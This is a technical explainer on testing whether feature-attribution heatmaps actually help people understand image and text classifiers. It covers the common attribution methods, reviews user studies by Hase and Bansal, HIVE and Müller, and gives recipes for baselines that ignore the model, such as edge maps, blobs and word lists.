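# Testing whether feature-attribution explanations are useful to people, with baselines that ignore the model

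## Feature attributions and what it means for one to be useful

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "fireboat". The class with the highest score is its prediction. Most image classifiers today are neural networks with millions of learned weights, and reading those weights doesn't explain why a particular picture got its label.

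A feature attribution assigns an importance score to each part of a model's input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table). The score is supposed to show how much that part contributed to the output. For pictures, people usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the image, called an attribution map or saliency map. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, count feature attributions among the most common explanations of models that are already trained.

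It is less clear whether the heatmaps help anyone. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps sometimes improve people's performance, but quite often have no effect or even worsen it.

### A small example

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with three inputs: income (in tens of thousands), number of open debts, and years in the current job. The model is linear:

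score = 1 + 2 × income − 3 × debts + 0.5 × years

An applicant with an income of 4, two debts and six years in the job scores 1 + 8 − 6 + 3 = 6, and the bank lends whenever the score is above zero. The obvious attribution multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's value, which gives +8 for income, −6 for debts and +3 for years. An attribution could also report the coefficients themselves, or measure each contribution against that of another applicant, such as an average one with an income of 3, one debt and eight years in the job, who scores 8.

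| Input | Value | Coefficient | Contribution measured from zero | Contribution measured from the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | +2 | +8 | +2 |
| Debts | 2 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| Years in job | 6 | +0.5 | +3 | −1 |

Debts have the largest coefficient, income has the largest product, and years in the job switch from helping the applicant to hurting when the applicant is compared with an average person. All three columns are correct, but they measure different things. They differ even though this model is fully visible, and with a neural network nobody can check the arithmetic by eye.

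### How the common methods work

A neural network has no fixed coefficients, but the gradient is a local substitute for them. It measures how fast the class score changes when one pixel changes slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) based gradient saliency on this, taking the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel as that pixel's importance (for colour images, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels).

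Raw gradient maps tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many copies of the picture, each with random noise added. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

Gradients have a second weakness: they vanish wherever the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input function that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only input there is gets no credit for the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference input $x'$, usually a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual picture $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

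$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions then sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the two outputs. The formula reproduces the last column of the loan table when the reference is the average applicant.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works deeper in the network, at the last convolutional layer. This layer holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero. The result is coarse (14 by 14 cells in one widely used network), and software stretches it to the size of the picture. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), deeper layers tend to carry more information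 about the class than single pixels do, which is the reason to accept the loss of detail.

The remaining three methods can work without gradients, by changing the input and observing the output. Occlusion, as described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slides a grey square across the picture and records the probability of the correct class at each position. In one of the paper's examples, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if a ball was still in view.

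LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many copies of an input, each with some words or image patches blanked out, and runs the classifier on them. It then fits a simple linear model that approximates the classifier near the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. One version starts at a reference input, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order of switching. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to try, so practical versions estimate the average.

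These methods can disagree even when the function is fully known. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the minimum of two inputs. When the inputs change from a reference of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit for this rise to the first input, while the Shapley average gives half to each. The researchers call preferring one answer "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what measurement would settle the choice.

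### Faithful, plausible, useful

People praise explanations for three different properties, often without saying which. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for keeping these two apart, because a judge who trusts a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score may be worse off than one who has no explanation. Usefulness is how much the explanation measurably improves people's performance on a stated task. The task must be stated because the same heatmap might help a developer find a bug but not help a radiologist.

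Each of the three can occur alone.

An attribution map can look plausible but reflect little of what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested attribution methods on a network trained on random labels, which could do no better than guess. As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts, many of the methods still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero, very similar to those for a properly trained network. Such maps are almost no help to someone who has to tell the two networks apart.

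*Faithful only.* Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that the speckle in raw gradient maps is accurate, and that pixels scattered across the image really are central to the decision. If so, the map is faithful and a person can do very little with it. A less exotic case comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*. They trained a network on synthetic pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy while using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map of that network leaves the central object blank, and most viewers would conclude that the map is broken. (They might still learn something from it, if they trusted it.)

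An attribution can be useful without being faithful or plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users follow the explanations that look more plausible and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A system could also do without plausibility by highlighting commas when the model is right and full stops when it is wrong. Users who get feedback would soon learn the pattern, and their accuracy would go up.

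The last case is why Jacovi and Goldberg say that user performance is no evidence of faithfulness. They also argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement, since people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. That leaves indirect measures, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the proxies researchers use rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

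### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts ways of evaluating explanations into three kinds, and this scheme is still in use.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task or part of it. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation, or students use a homework-hint system and then sit a test. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence but takes the most resources. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that it is important to compare the explanations with ones written by other people.

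Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task, so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to change. The scheme groups these tasks together, but they measure different things. Choosing the better-looking explanation measures plausibility. Forward simulation can measure how useful an explanation is for predicting the model's output, if people also do the task without the explanation.

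Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula as a proxy for an explanation's quality, without involving people. The formula might count the features the explanation mentions, or measure how much deleting the heatmap's highest-ranked pixels lowers the class score. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or explanation in question.

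That validation is often missing. Baer and colleagues note that the field relies mostly on functional evaluation, and they tested whether one functional property, the correctness of an explanation, affects how well people can predict a model's decisions. Their 200 participants predicted the decisions of a simulated time-series classifier from heatmaps that overlapped the true cause by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but it did not fall further between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfectly correct heatmaps, only some participants predicted well above chance. So faithfulness matters to people, at least in this task, but a modest improvement in a faithfulness score may not help them. Researchers who want to claim that an explanation is useful have to measure its usefulness.

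### Why a good result with people can mean little

Researchers have often judged attribution maps by whether they highlight the right object. Selvaraju and colleagues say that a good visual explanation should, among other things, locate the target class in the image. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they inspected 200 images, partly to see whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. These checks are sensible, but they are closer to tests of plausibility than of faithfulness. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an object's surroundings may well contribute to the prediction, and mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlights the leaf.

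Most photographs in the standard image datasets show one main object. A heatmap that highlights this object will look equally convincing to a person whether the network relied on the object, relied on the background, or was not used to make the heatmap at all. An edge detector, which only marks sharp changes in brightness, can produce images very similar to some saliency maps.

This undermines the usual comparison between people who see explanations and people who don't. Imagine a forward simulation study (the numbers are invented) in which participants predict the classifier's label correctly 60% of the time without explanations and 75% of the time with heatmaps. A third group sees a soft blob that somebody drew over the main object without running the classifier, and they reach 74%. Nearly all of the heatmaps' 15-point gain then came from something other than information about the classifier.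 Perhaps the blob drew attention to a small object, or made people slow down and look again. Without the third group, the experimenters would have credited the attribution method with the whole gain.

A tie with the blob would show that this task, with these images, gave faithful heatmaps no chance to do better. The real heatmaps could still be faithful. Beating the blob would not be conclusive either, since the system that highlighted punctuation would also beat it. Still, a heatmap made without the model is the easiest control to add, and a positive result is very hard to interpret without one. Müller's review found that the measured effects of saliency maps depend heavily on what the experimenters compared them with.

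### Two senses of "baseline"

In an experiment, a baseline is a comparison condition in which participants see either no explanation or a heatmap made without the model. In the technical literature on attribution, the word means an input, or part of one, that stands for the absence of information.

One technical use of "baseline" is in methods such as Integrated Gradients. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines this baseline as an uninformative reference input, for example a black image, to which the model gives a score near zero. If the reference is black, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, because the ball's pixels do not differ from the reference.

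The other is in pixel-removal metrics such as deletion, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels step by step and tracks how fast the class score falls. The filler can be zeros, noise or a local average. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the filler. They proved that this happens even for linear models. With zeros, the best-scoring methods include Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which for a linear model amount to the products in the loan table. With added uniform noise, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad score best, and for such a model they amount to the coefficients.

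"Reference input" and "replacement value" are clearer names for the technical objects, and they leave "baseline" free for the comparison condition. A paper that reports results "against several baselines" may have varied only the colour of the deleted pixels and not tested whether a heatmap made without the model would have done just as well.

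## Choosing what participants do and how their answers are scored

Most researchers test whether explanations are useful with one of five tasks, each used to answer a different practical question. In every task, participants can reach a certain score while knowing nothing about the model. Testers should work out that score before they collect data, because it can be surprisingly high.

| Task | What the participant sees | Score | Score without understanding the model | Practical question |
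|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the explanation | An input, the model's output and the explanation | Average rating | Any rating | Will people accept the explanation? |
| Predict the output | Explained examples, then a new input | Share of outputs predicted correctly | 50% for guessing between two outputs; the model's own accuracy for someone who always names the true class | Can people anticipate the model? |
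| Predict the output after a change | An explained input and an edited copy of it | Share of outputs predicted correctly | 50% if half of the edits change the output | Do people know what would change a decision? |
| Decide whether the model is right | An input with one or more possible outputs, each with an explanation | Share of correct verdicts or choices | The model's own accuracy for someone who always agrees; 25% for guessing among four options | Can people catch the model's mistakes? |
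| Name the feature | Several explained inputs | Share of cases in which the participant names the true feature | 50% with two candidates, if each is the answer equally often | Can people find out that a model relies on the wrong thing? |

The main experiments below date from 2017 to 2021 and tested models far smaller than today's. The percentages they report apply to those models, but their designs are still usable.

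### Rating the explanation

Participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and rate the explanation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had participants answer "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. They told participants to give a high rating whenever the explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, even if the prediction was wrong. LIME's ratings averaged 5.36 on tabular data and 4.78 on film reviews. Individual ratings varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 in both cases.

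An average rating of 4.78 is hard to interpret because there is no chance level to compare it with, and someone who has understood nothing can give a 7 as easily as a 2. People also use scales differently, so ratings are most informative when the same people rate several explanations. Even then, ratings measure only plausibility, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions of the model's output.

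In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. On average, participants wanted 6.2% higher accuracy for low-risk uses such as recognising birds, and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving. These answers have a unit, accuracy, but they are still opinions and can shift. The same participants lowered their average rating of their own understanding from 3.8 (close to "good") to 3.5 after seeing how they had done on the objective task.

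### Predicting the model's output

Forward simulation is often too easy when people can see the explanation of the input they are judging. The LIME explanations that Hase and Bansal showed to participants included the predicted output itself, so anyone could have read off the answer. The researchers therefore tested people on inputs that came without explanations, in four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's predictions.
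2. They predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The score is the change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4.

One neural network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They were right about 81% and 83% of the time, respectively. A participant who could tell whether a review was positive would therefore have agreed with the first network about 81% of the time by giving the true label and ignoring the network. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, faces the same problem. It points out that if a model is often right, an explanation method that uses no information about the model's internals can still help to predict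 its behaviour.

Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct positives, false positives, correct negatives and false negatives, so that always naming the true label scores 50%. *ALMANACS* instead takes its test inputs from a different distribution than the training examples, so that interpolating between those examples is not enough to score well.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The study tested five kinds of explanation, of which only LIME was a plain feature attribution. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction rarely changes, Prototype shows the most similar known case, Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that flips the prediction, and Composite combines the other four.

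Before they saw explanations, participants predicted 69.7% of the outputs correctly. LIME added 5.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +15. The changes for the other four explanation methods ranged from −2.6 to +0.9 points. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the intervals are so wide that the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five or even ten points from LIME.

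### Predicting the output after a change

Someone who can predict a decision may still not know what would reverse it. An attribution that reports the coefficients makes it easy to work out whether the bank would still lend to the earlier loan applicant, who has a score of 6, if she took on two more debts. Each debt lowers her score by 3 points, so it would drop to 0 and the bank would refuse. Someone who knew only that the bank had approved her first application would have to guess.

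Hase and Bansal tested this with the same models and explanations. They showed participants up to 32 inputs, each with its true label, the model's prediction and an edited copy, and asked them to predict the model's output on the copy. In the second round, participants also saw explanations of the original predictions. The edits replaced a few words with similar ones or changed one to three columns of a record. Half of the edits changed the model's prediction, so a participant who always answered "no change" would have scored 50%.

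The network classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited copy replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny moment". LIME had given positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a negative one to "sucks", which suggested that the prediction would stay the same, and it did. With LIME or Prototype explanations, 5 of 6 answers were right, up from 3 of 6 without. In another case, replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and making two other changes flipped the prediction to negative. LIME had given every listed word a weight below 0.04, so its explanation gave no sign that the prediction would flip. Only 7 of 13 answers were right across all methods.

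Participants averaged 63.1% accuracy before seeing explanations. Prototype added 9.5 points (interval about 1 to 18), and LIME added 5.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. When Hase and Bansal pooled both prediction tests and split the results by type of data, LIME added 11.3 points on the personal records (interval about 2 to 20).

These two gains are the only statistically significant ones among twenty comparisons, ten for each way of dividing the data. Even if no explanation helped anyone, about one in twenty comparisons would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. LIME's gain on tabular data is a good reason to run a larger test, but it is not yet strong evidence that LIME helps.

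### Deciding whether the model is right

Kim, Meister and colleagues tested whether explanations help people catch mistakes. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two of the methods they tested, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. BagNet is a classifier that scores small patches of an image separately, adds up the scores for each class, and predicts the class with the highest sum. Its heatmaps show these patch scores, so they are faithful by construction.

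In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The last column below averages their accuracy on right predictions and their accuracy on wrong ones, which is what they would score if half the predictions were right.

| Heatmap and images | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right | Accuracy on an even mix |
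|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 59.0% |
| Grad-CAM, everyday images | 70.8% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| BagNet, everyday images | 66.0% | 64.4% | 50.8% |

The first two columns of percentages together show that people mostly believed whatever the model predicted. Reporting only the first column would make the heatmaps look good, even though a participant who agreed with every prediction would score 100% there, and 90% overall on a model that is right 90% of the time.

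The researchers' main test was the distinction task, in which participants cannot simply agree with every explanation. Participants saw one image and four heatmaps, each explaining a different candidate class, and picked the class they thought was correct. The researchers left out the class names because participants could otherwise have recognised the object and ignored the heatmaps. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps picked the right class 71.2% of the time for birds that the model classified correctly, and 26.4% of the time for birds that it got wrong.

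Participants also had to pick the class they thought the model had predicted. When the model was wrong, participants with Grad-CAM maps found its choice 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they found the correct species. So the maps gave them some idea of what the model had chosen, but almost none of whether the choice was right. Participants with BagNet heatmaps did worse, although they only had to find the heatmap with the strongest colours. They found the model's choice 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. BagNet's heatmaps for the leading classes probably look too similar for people to tell apart, which makes them an example of a faithful explanation that people can't use.

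*HIVE* did not include a condition without explanations, because without class names or heatmaps participants would have had no basis for choosing an answer. Comparing their scores with guessing is more defensible here than in most tests, because an edge map would look the same for all four classes and leave people at 25%. However, participants could still beat 25% by picking the heatmap that covered the bird best, which takes no knowledge of how the model works.

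### Naming the feature the model relies on

To score this task, the tester has to know which feature the model relies on, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore added a feature of their own by writing captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on these pictures. For one network the caption always named the correct class, and for the other three a random word replaced it at different rates. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions. Accuracy would stay high if the network had been using the picture itself and fall if it had been relying on the caption.

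Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk took part. The experiment used two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and two of the networks, one trained with reliable captions and one with random captions. Each participant saw maps from only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of class and method. In each task they looked at four pictures with their attribution maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the model on 10-point scales. They also rated their confidence on a 5-point scale.

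Participants identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or chose the wrong one. They were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so a developer using these maps would have had no warning that the conclusion was wrong.

The result could mean that the maps failed to show what the network relied on, or that they showed it in a form people could not read. Another group, given an oracle explanation (a map drawn from the known answer), would have helped to tell which. A fair test also needs as many models that rely on the caption as models that don't. All four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption when classifying cabs, so a participant who always chose the picture would have been right about every cab.

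### Design choices common to all the tasks

Testers have to decide whether participants can see the explanations while they answer. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) showed explanations only during training, because otherwise an explanation that simply encoded the prediction would earn a perfect score. But participants then have to rely on memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples, and Colin and colleagues kept the latest training examples on the screen to reduce the load on memory.

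A test that hides the explanations measures whether people have learned a rule that works on new inputs, while one that shows them measures help with the case at hand, which is closer to what a radiologist with a heatmap on the screen would get. Prototype explanations helped Hase and Bansal's participants only in the test where the explanations stayed visible, and the researchers suspect that the visibility is why they helped. A tester who keeps explanations visible has to correct for any that reveal the answer.

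Hase and Bansal tested the same people without explanations and then with them, and credited any improvement to the explanations. Colin and colleagues object that people also learn from doing the task once. Practice probably did not help much in forward simulation, where four of the five average changes were near zero or negative, although tiredness could have cancelled out a benefit from practice. Hase and Bansal could have measured the effect of practice directly by having another group do both rounds without explanations. Reversing the order for half of the participants would not have solved the problem, since people can't unlearn an explanation.

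Colin and colleagues put each participant in only one condition. This design takes more people, but it lets testers add a new method later and compare it with the old results. The study needed about 240 participants for each of three sets of images, or 30 per condition.

The task determines whether answers are scored against the model's outputs or the true labels. In forward simulation, the correct answer is the model's prediction, even if the model misclassified a husky as a wolf. Colin and colleagues withheld the true labels from participants during training because they saw no purpose in showing them and thought the labels could bias participants. Half of the model's predictions on their husky and wolf images were wrong, as in Hase and Bansal's data, so people who relied on what they knew about animals would score about 50%.

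When participants judge whether the model is right, their answers are scored against the true label, so the tester has to keep them from using what they already know. This is one reason Kim, Meister and colleagues used bird species that most people can't tell apart. When they showed participants the true class for the everyday images, accuracy fell slightly. They suggest that participants may have begun to favour heatmaps that sat neatly on the named object.

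With balanced data, participants see a model that is wrong half of the time, while the real one might be wrong in one case out of ten or a hundred. Such a test can show whether the explanations contain usable information, but it is a poor guide to how much people will rely on the model at work, a disadvantage that papers seldom discuss.

Online participants may click through without reading, so Colin and colleagues excluded anyone who failed any of three checks. The first two were a practice session on an easier version of the task and a quiz about the instructions. The third was a catch trial in each test, which asked about an image that was still on the screen with its answer. Hase and Bansal excluded two people who did badly on a screening test and one who finished far too quickly. Testers should fix their exclusion rules in advance and apply them equally to every condition. Removing weak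 participants only from the explanation group could make useless explanations appear to help.

Most testers recruit laypeople. At least 61.8% of the 68 studies in Müller's review did, and the true share is probably higher because another 16.2% did not describe their participants. Only 8.8% used experts in the subject of the images, and 5.9% used AI experts. Laypeople are cheap to recruit (one of the Grad-CAM studies in *HIVE* cost $70 for 50 participants). They are adequate if the images show everyday objects and the question is what people in general can learn from a heatmap, but they can't stand in for experts such as radiologists.

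There is little evidence on how expertise affects the usefulness of saliency maps. In one study that Müller describes, AI experts gained no more from the maps than laypeople did when classifying simple images. In another, which used a realistic search for bugs, AI experts relied on the maps more than less experienced participants did. More experienced radiologists benefited more from detailed maps than from coarse ones, while the colour scheme mattered for less experienced ones. A tester interested in a particular group of users should recruit from that group.

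### Judging the model or classifying the image

In four of the five tasks, participants judge the model or its output. In many studies, they instead classify the image themselves, with the model's prediction and a heatmap as help. They are scored on their own accuracy, so a participant who always copies the model's prediction matches the model's accuracy without understanding anything. In Müller's review, 54.4% of the studies directed people's attention to the model, 39.7% to the image, and the rest to both.

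Across all tasks, 47 of the studies compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of these, 55.3% reported a benefit in at least one result, 70.2% reported no effect in at least one result, and 29.8% reported harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. Müller found that benefits were more common when people judged the model than when they classified the image.

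Explanations helped most consistently when people looked for a bug or bias, though the caption experiment is one of the exceptions. With saliency maps, participants more often noticed that a model relied on something it shouldn't, and they were less willing to recommend a faulty model for sale. Maps also helped people learn how a model told similar leaves apart. They did not help people understand why a model confused two similar species of fox, probably because attribution maps only mark locations. Both species have their ears in the same place, so the maps for the right and wrong answers looked nearly the same.

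In image classification, saliency maps mostly did not help, whether the task was easy or hard. They did not improve estimates of people's ages from their faces, and they usually did not help doctors with medical images or sonar experts with pictures of mines. They did help when people used them as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart and were then tested.

Maps tended to help people judge the model when its prediction was wrong, by showing that it had relied on an odd part of the image. But when people classified images themselves, maps helped only when the model was right. In one medical study, maps led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy patients.

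The difference between judging the model and classifying the image is plausible, but it comes from a qualitative reading of the studies and has no effect size. Few studies used more than one kind of task, so the comparison is between experiments that also differed in their images, models and participants. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. Müller also admits that the boundary between the two kinds of task is blurred. She counted accepting or rejecting a model's label as judging the model, and matching a word to part of an image as classification, although the two tasks have the same structure.

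*HIVE* and one other study did report benefits in simple image classification, but both used chance as the comparison. In the other study, participants recognised objects more easily from image segments selected by an attribution method than from segments selected at random. An edge detector also responds more strongly to objects than to empty sky, so it might have selected equally good segments.

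## Building explanations that ignore the model

A baseline explanation can be anything from a blank image to an expert's hand-drawn heatmap, and the choice determines what a comparison can show. Attribution maps may beat random noise only because they highlight the main object. If they also beat a box drawn around that object, they probably contain information about the classifier. The table sorts the usual baselines by the information used to build them.

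| What goes in | Examples for images | What real attribution maps show by doing better |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Blank map, random map, blob in the centre | They depend on the picture in some useful way |
| The input | Edge detector, local variance, bottom-up saliency, salient-object detector, eye-fixation predictor | They contain more than what stands out in the picture |
| Human annotation | Box around the object, map of the regions people find important | They contain more than people would have pointed to anyway |
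| The model's outputs | Other pictures shown with the model's predictions | They contain more than people can learn by watching the model |
| A mismatched source | Another picture's map, a map from a network with random weights | They depend on this picture, or on what the network learned |

A blob, an edge map and a box around the object are model-independent, because they can be made without the classifier. Pictures shown with the model's predictions are an output-only explanation. LIME and occlusion also use only the model's outputs, but they query the model on altered copies of the input. The picture baseline uses predictions on ordinary inputs, which anyone who has worked with the model for a while could have collected.

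Every baseline needs its own group of participants. A tester who can include only one baseline should choose one that usually highlights the object in the image. Of these, a salient-object detector is probably the hardest to beat, and a blurred edge map is the easiest to make.

### Recipes for images

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a blob in the centre often covers the object. Its value at row $i$ and column $j$ is

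$$B_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-i_0)^2+(j-j_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $(i_0, j_0)$ is the centre of the picture and $\sigma$ sets the width. The part of the blob above half its maximum is a disc with an area of about $4.36\,\sigma^2$. To cover a fifth of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sigma$ has to be 48 pixels. For a random map, draw a random number for every pixel and blur the result until it is as smooth as the real maps.

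For an edge map, convert the picture to grey, call the brightness at each pixel $g_{ij}$, and compute

$$E_{ij} = \sqrt{(g_{i,j+1}-g_{i,j-1})^2 + (g_{i+1,j}-g_{i-1,j})^2}$$

In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels are about equally bright, so $E$ is close to zero. At the edge of a dark mast, where the brightness drops from 200 to 40, $E$ is 160. Standard edge detectors such as the Sobel filter also average these differences over adjacent rows or columns, which makes them less sensitive to noise. The result looks like a line drawing, and blurring turns the lines into patches that could be mistaken for a heatmap.

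Local variance is, similarly, computed from the image alone: it is the variance of the brightness in a small window around each pixel. It responds to texture as well as outlines, so a patterned carpet can score higher than the dog lying on it. Bottom-up saliency algorithms highlight whatever differs from its surroundings in colour, brightness or orientation, such as a red berry among leaves. An eye-fixation predictor is usually a neural network trained on recordings of where people look.

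Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, studied heatmaps for a ResNet-34 classifier. They also ran PoolNet, which marks the most prominent object in a picture, on the same pictures without using the classifier. PoolNet may still highlight the same parts of a picture that the ResNet-34 responds to, because it builds on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the same photo collection used to train the ResNet-34. If Grad-CAM's heatmaps were only as useful as PoolNet's, they could still show what the ResNet-34 relied on, but equally useful maps could be made without it.

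A tester can make a baseline from human annotation by filling the box that an annotator drew around the object with ones, setting everything else to zero and blurring the edges. These boxes mark the true class, so if the classifier mistakes a parrot on a branch for a snake, the box will still be around the parrot. Nguyen and colleagues left out misclassified pictures when they compared heatmaps with boxes. Human attention maps take more work, because a separate group of people has to mark the regions they would use to name the object, and the tester then averages their marks.

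An output-only explanation can consist of a few other pictures with the classifier's predictions underneath. Similar pictures are more informative than random ones, but the similarity measure must not use the classifier's internals. Nguyen and colleagues showed participants the three most similar training images of the predicted class, but they measured similarity with the activations of the classifier's last convolutional layer, so their examples are not output-only. Measuring similarity with an unrelated network would fix this. Forward simulation studies often include an output-only baseline already. For example, Hase and Bansal's participants saw 16 examples with predictions before they saw any explanations.

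The simplest mismatched map comes from another picture. Shuffling the real maps so that no picture keeps its own matches their colours, area and smoothness. But many of the shuffled maps will highlight empty background, and participants who notice this may stop paying attention to any of the maps. Swapping maps only between pictures with the object in a similar place makes the baseline harder to beat. The other mismatched map comes from resetting all the network's weights to random values and running the same attribution method on the same picture.

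### Text and tables

| What goes in | Text | Table columns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random words, or always the first few | Random scores, or the same scores for every record |
| The input | Rare words, or words on a fixed list | How unusual each value is |
| Human annotation | Words that people marked as reasons | An expert's ranking of the columns |
| The model's outputs | Other texts with their predictions | Similar records with their predictions |
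| A mismatched source | Word scores from a network with random weights | Another record's scores |

A common measure of a word's rarity is the logarithm of $N/n$, where $N$ is the number of texts in a collection and $n$ is the number containing the word. In a collection of 10,000 film reviews, "the" scores almost zero and a word that occurs in ten reviews scores 6.9.

For sentiment, a fixed list of positive and negative words is a stronger baseline. In the review containing "pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", such a list would mark "sucks" as negative and "funny" as positive, as LIME did. A participant who did better with LIME on this review might have done just as well with the word list, but Hase and Bansal's study had no condition that could have shown this.

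For tables, an explanation that ignores the model can score each value by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviations among the bank's loan applicants are 2 for income, 1 for debts and 5 for years in the job, the earlier applicant scores +0.5, +1 and −0.4. Ranked by size, the order is debts, income, years, the same as for the model's own contributions measured from the average applicant (−3, +2 and −1). Only the sign for debts is wrong, and most people would correct it without being told, because they know debts count against a borrower.

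Networks with random weights make a weaker baseline for text than for images. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of short texts, computed word scores with Integrated Gradients, and then randomised the network layer by layer. The word scores soon had almost nothing in common with the originals. BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum of the scores of its numbers. With random weights, positive and negative scores largely cancel out. Using these word scores is therefore close to highlighting words at random, so a list of rare or emotional words is a better baseline.

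### Why such explanations can help people

An edge map is a function of the picture. If $x$ is the picture and $h(x)$ is its edge map, then for any label $y$

$$P(\text{model predicts } y \mid x, h(x)) = P(\text{model predicts } y \mid x)$$

An edge map contains no information about the model, but it can still raise people's scores because they take in only part of a picture. Someone who had taken in every pixel and could work out everything that follows from them would learn nothing from the map.

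A map that ignores the model can direct participants' attention. A participant who has overlooked a small bird in a hedge will find it if the map marks the spot. Once they recognise the bird, they can also predict the output of a classifier that is usually right about birds.

A map can also make people try harder. A colourful overlay may hold a bored online worker's attention for a few seconds longer, which could raise their accuracy by a few points.

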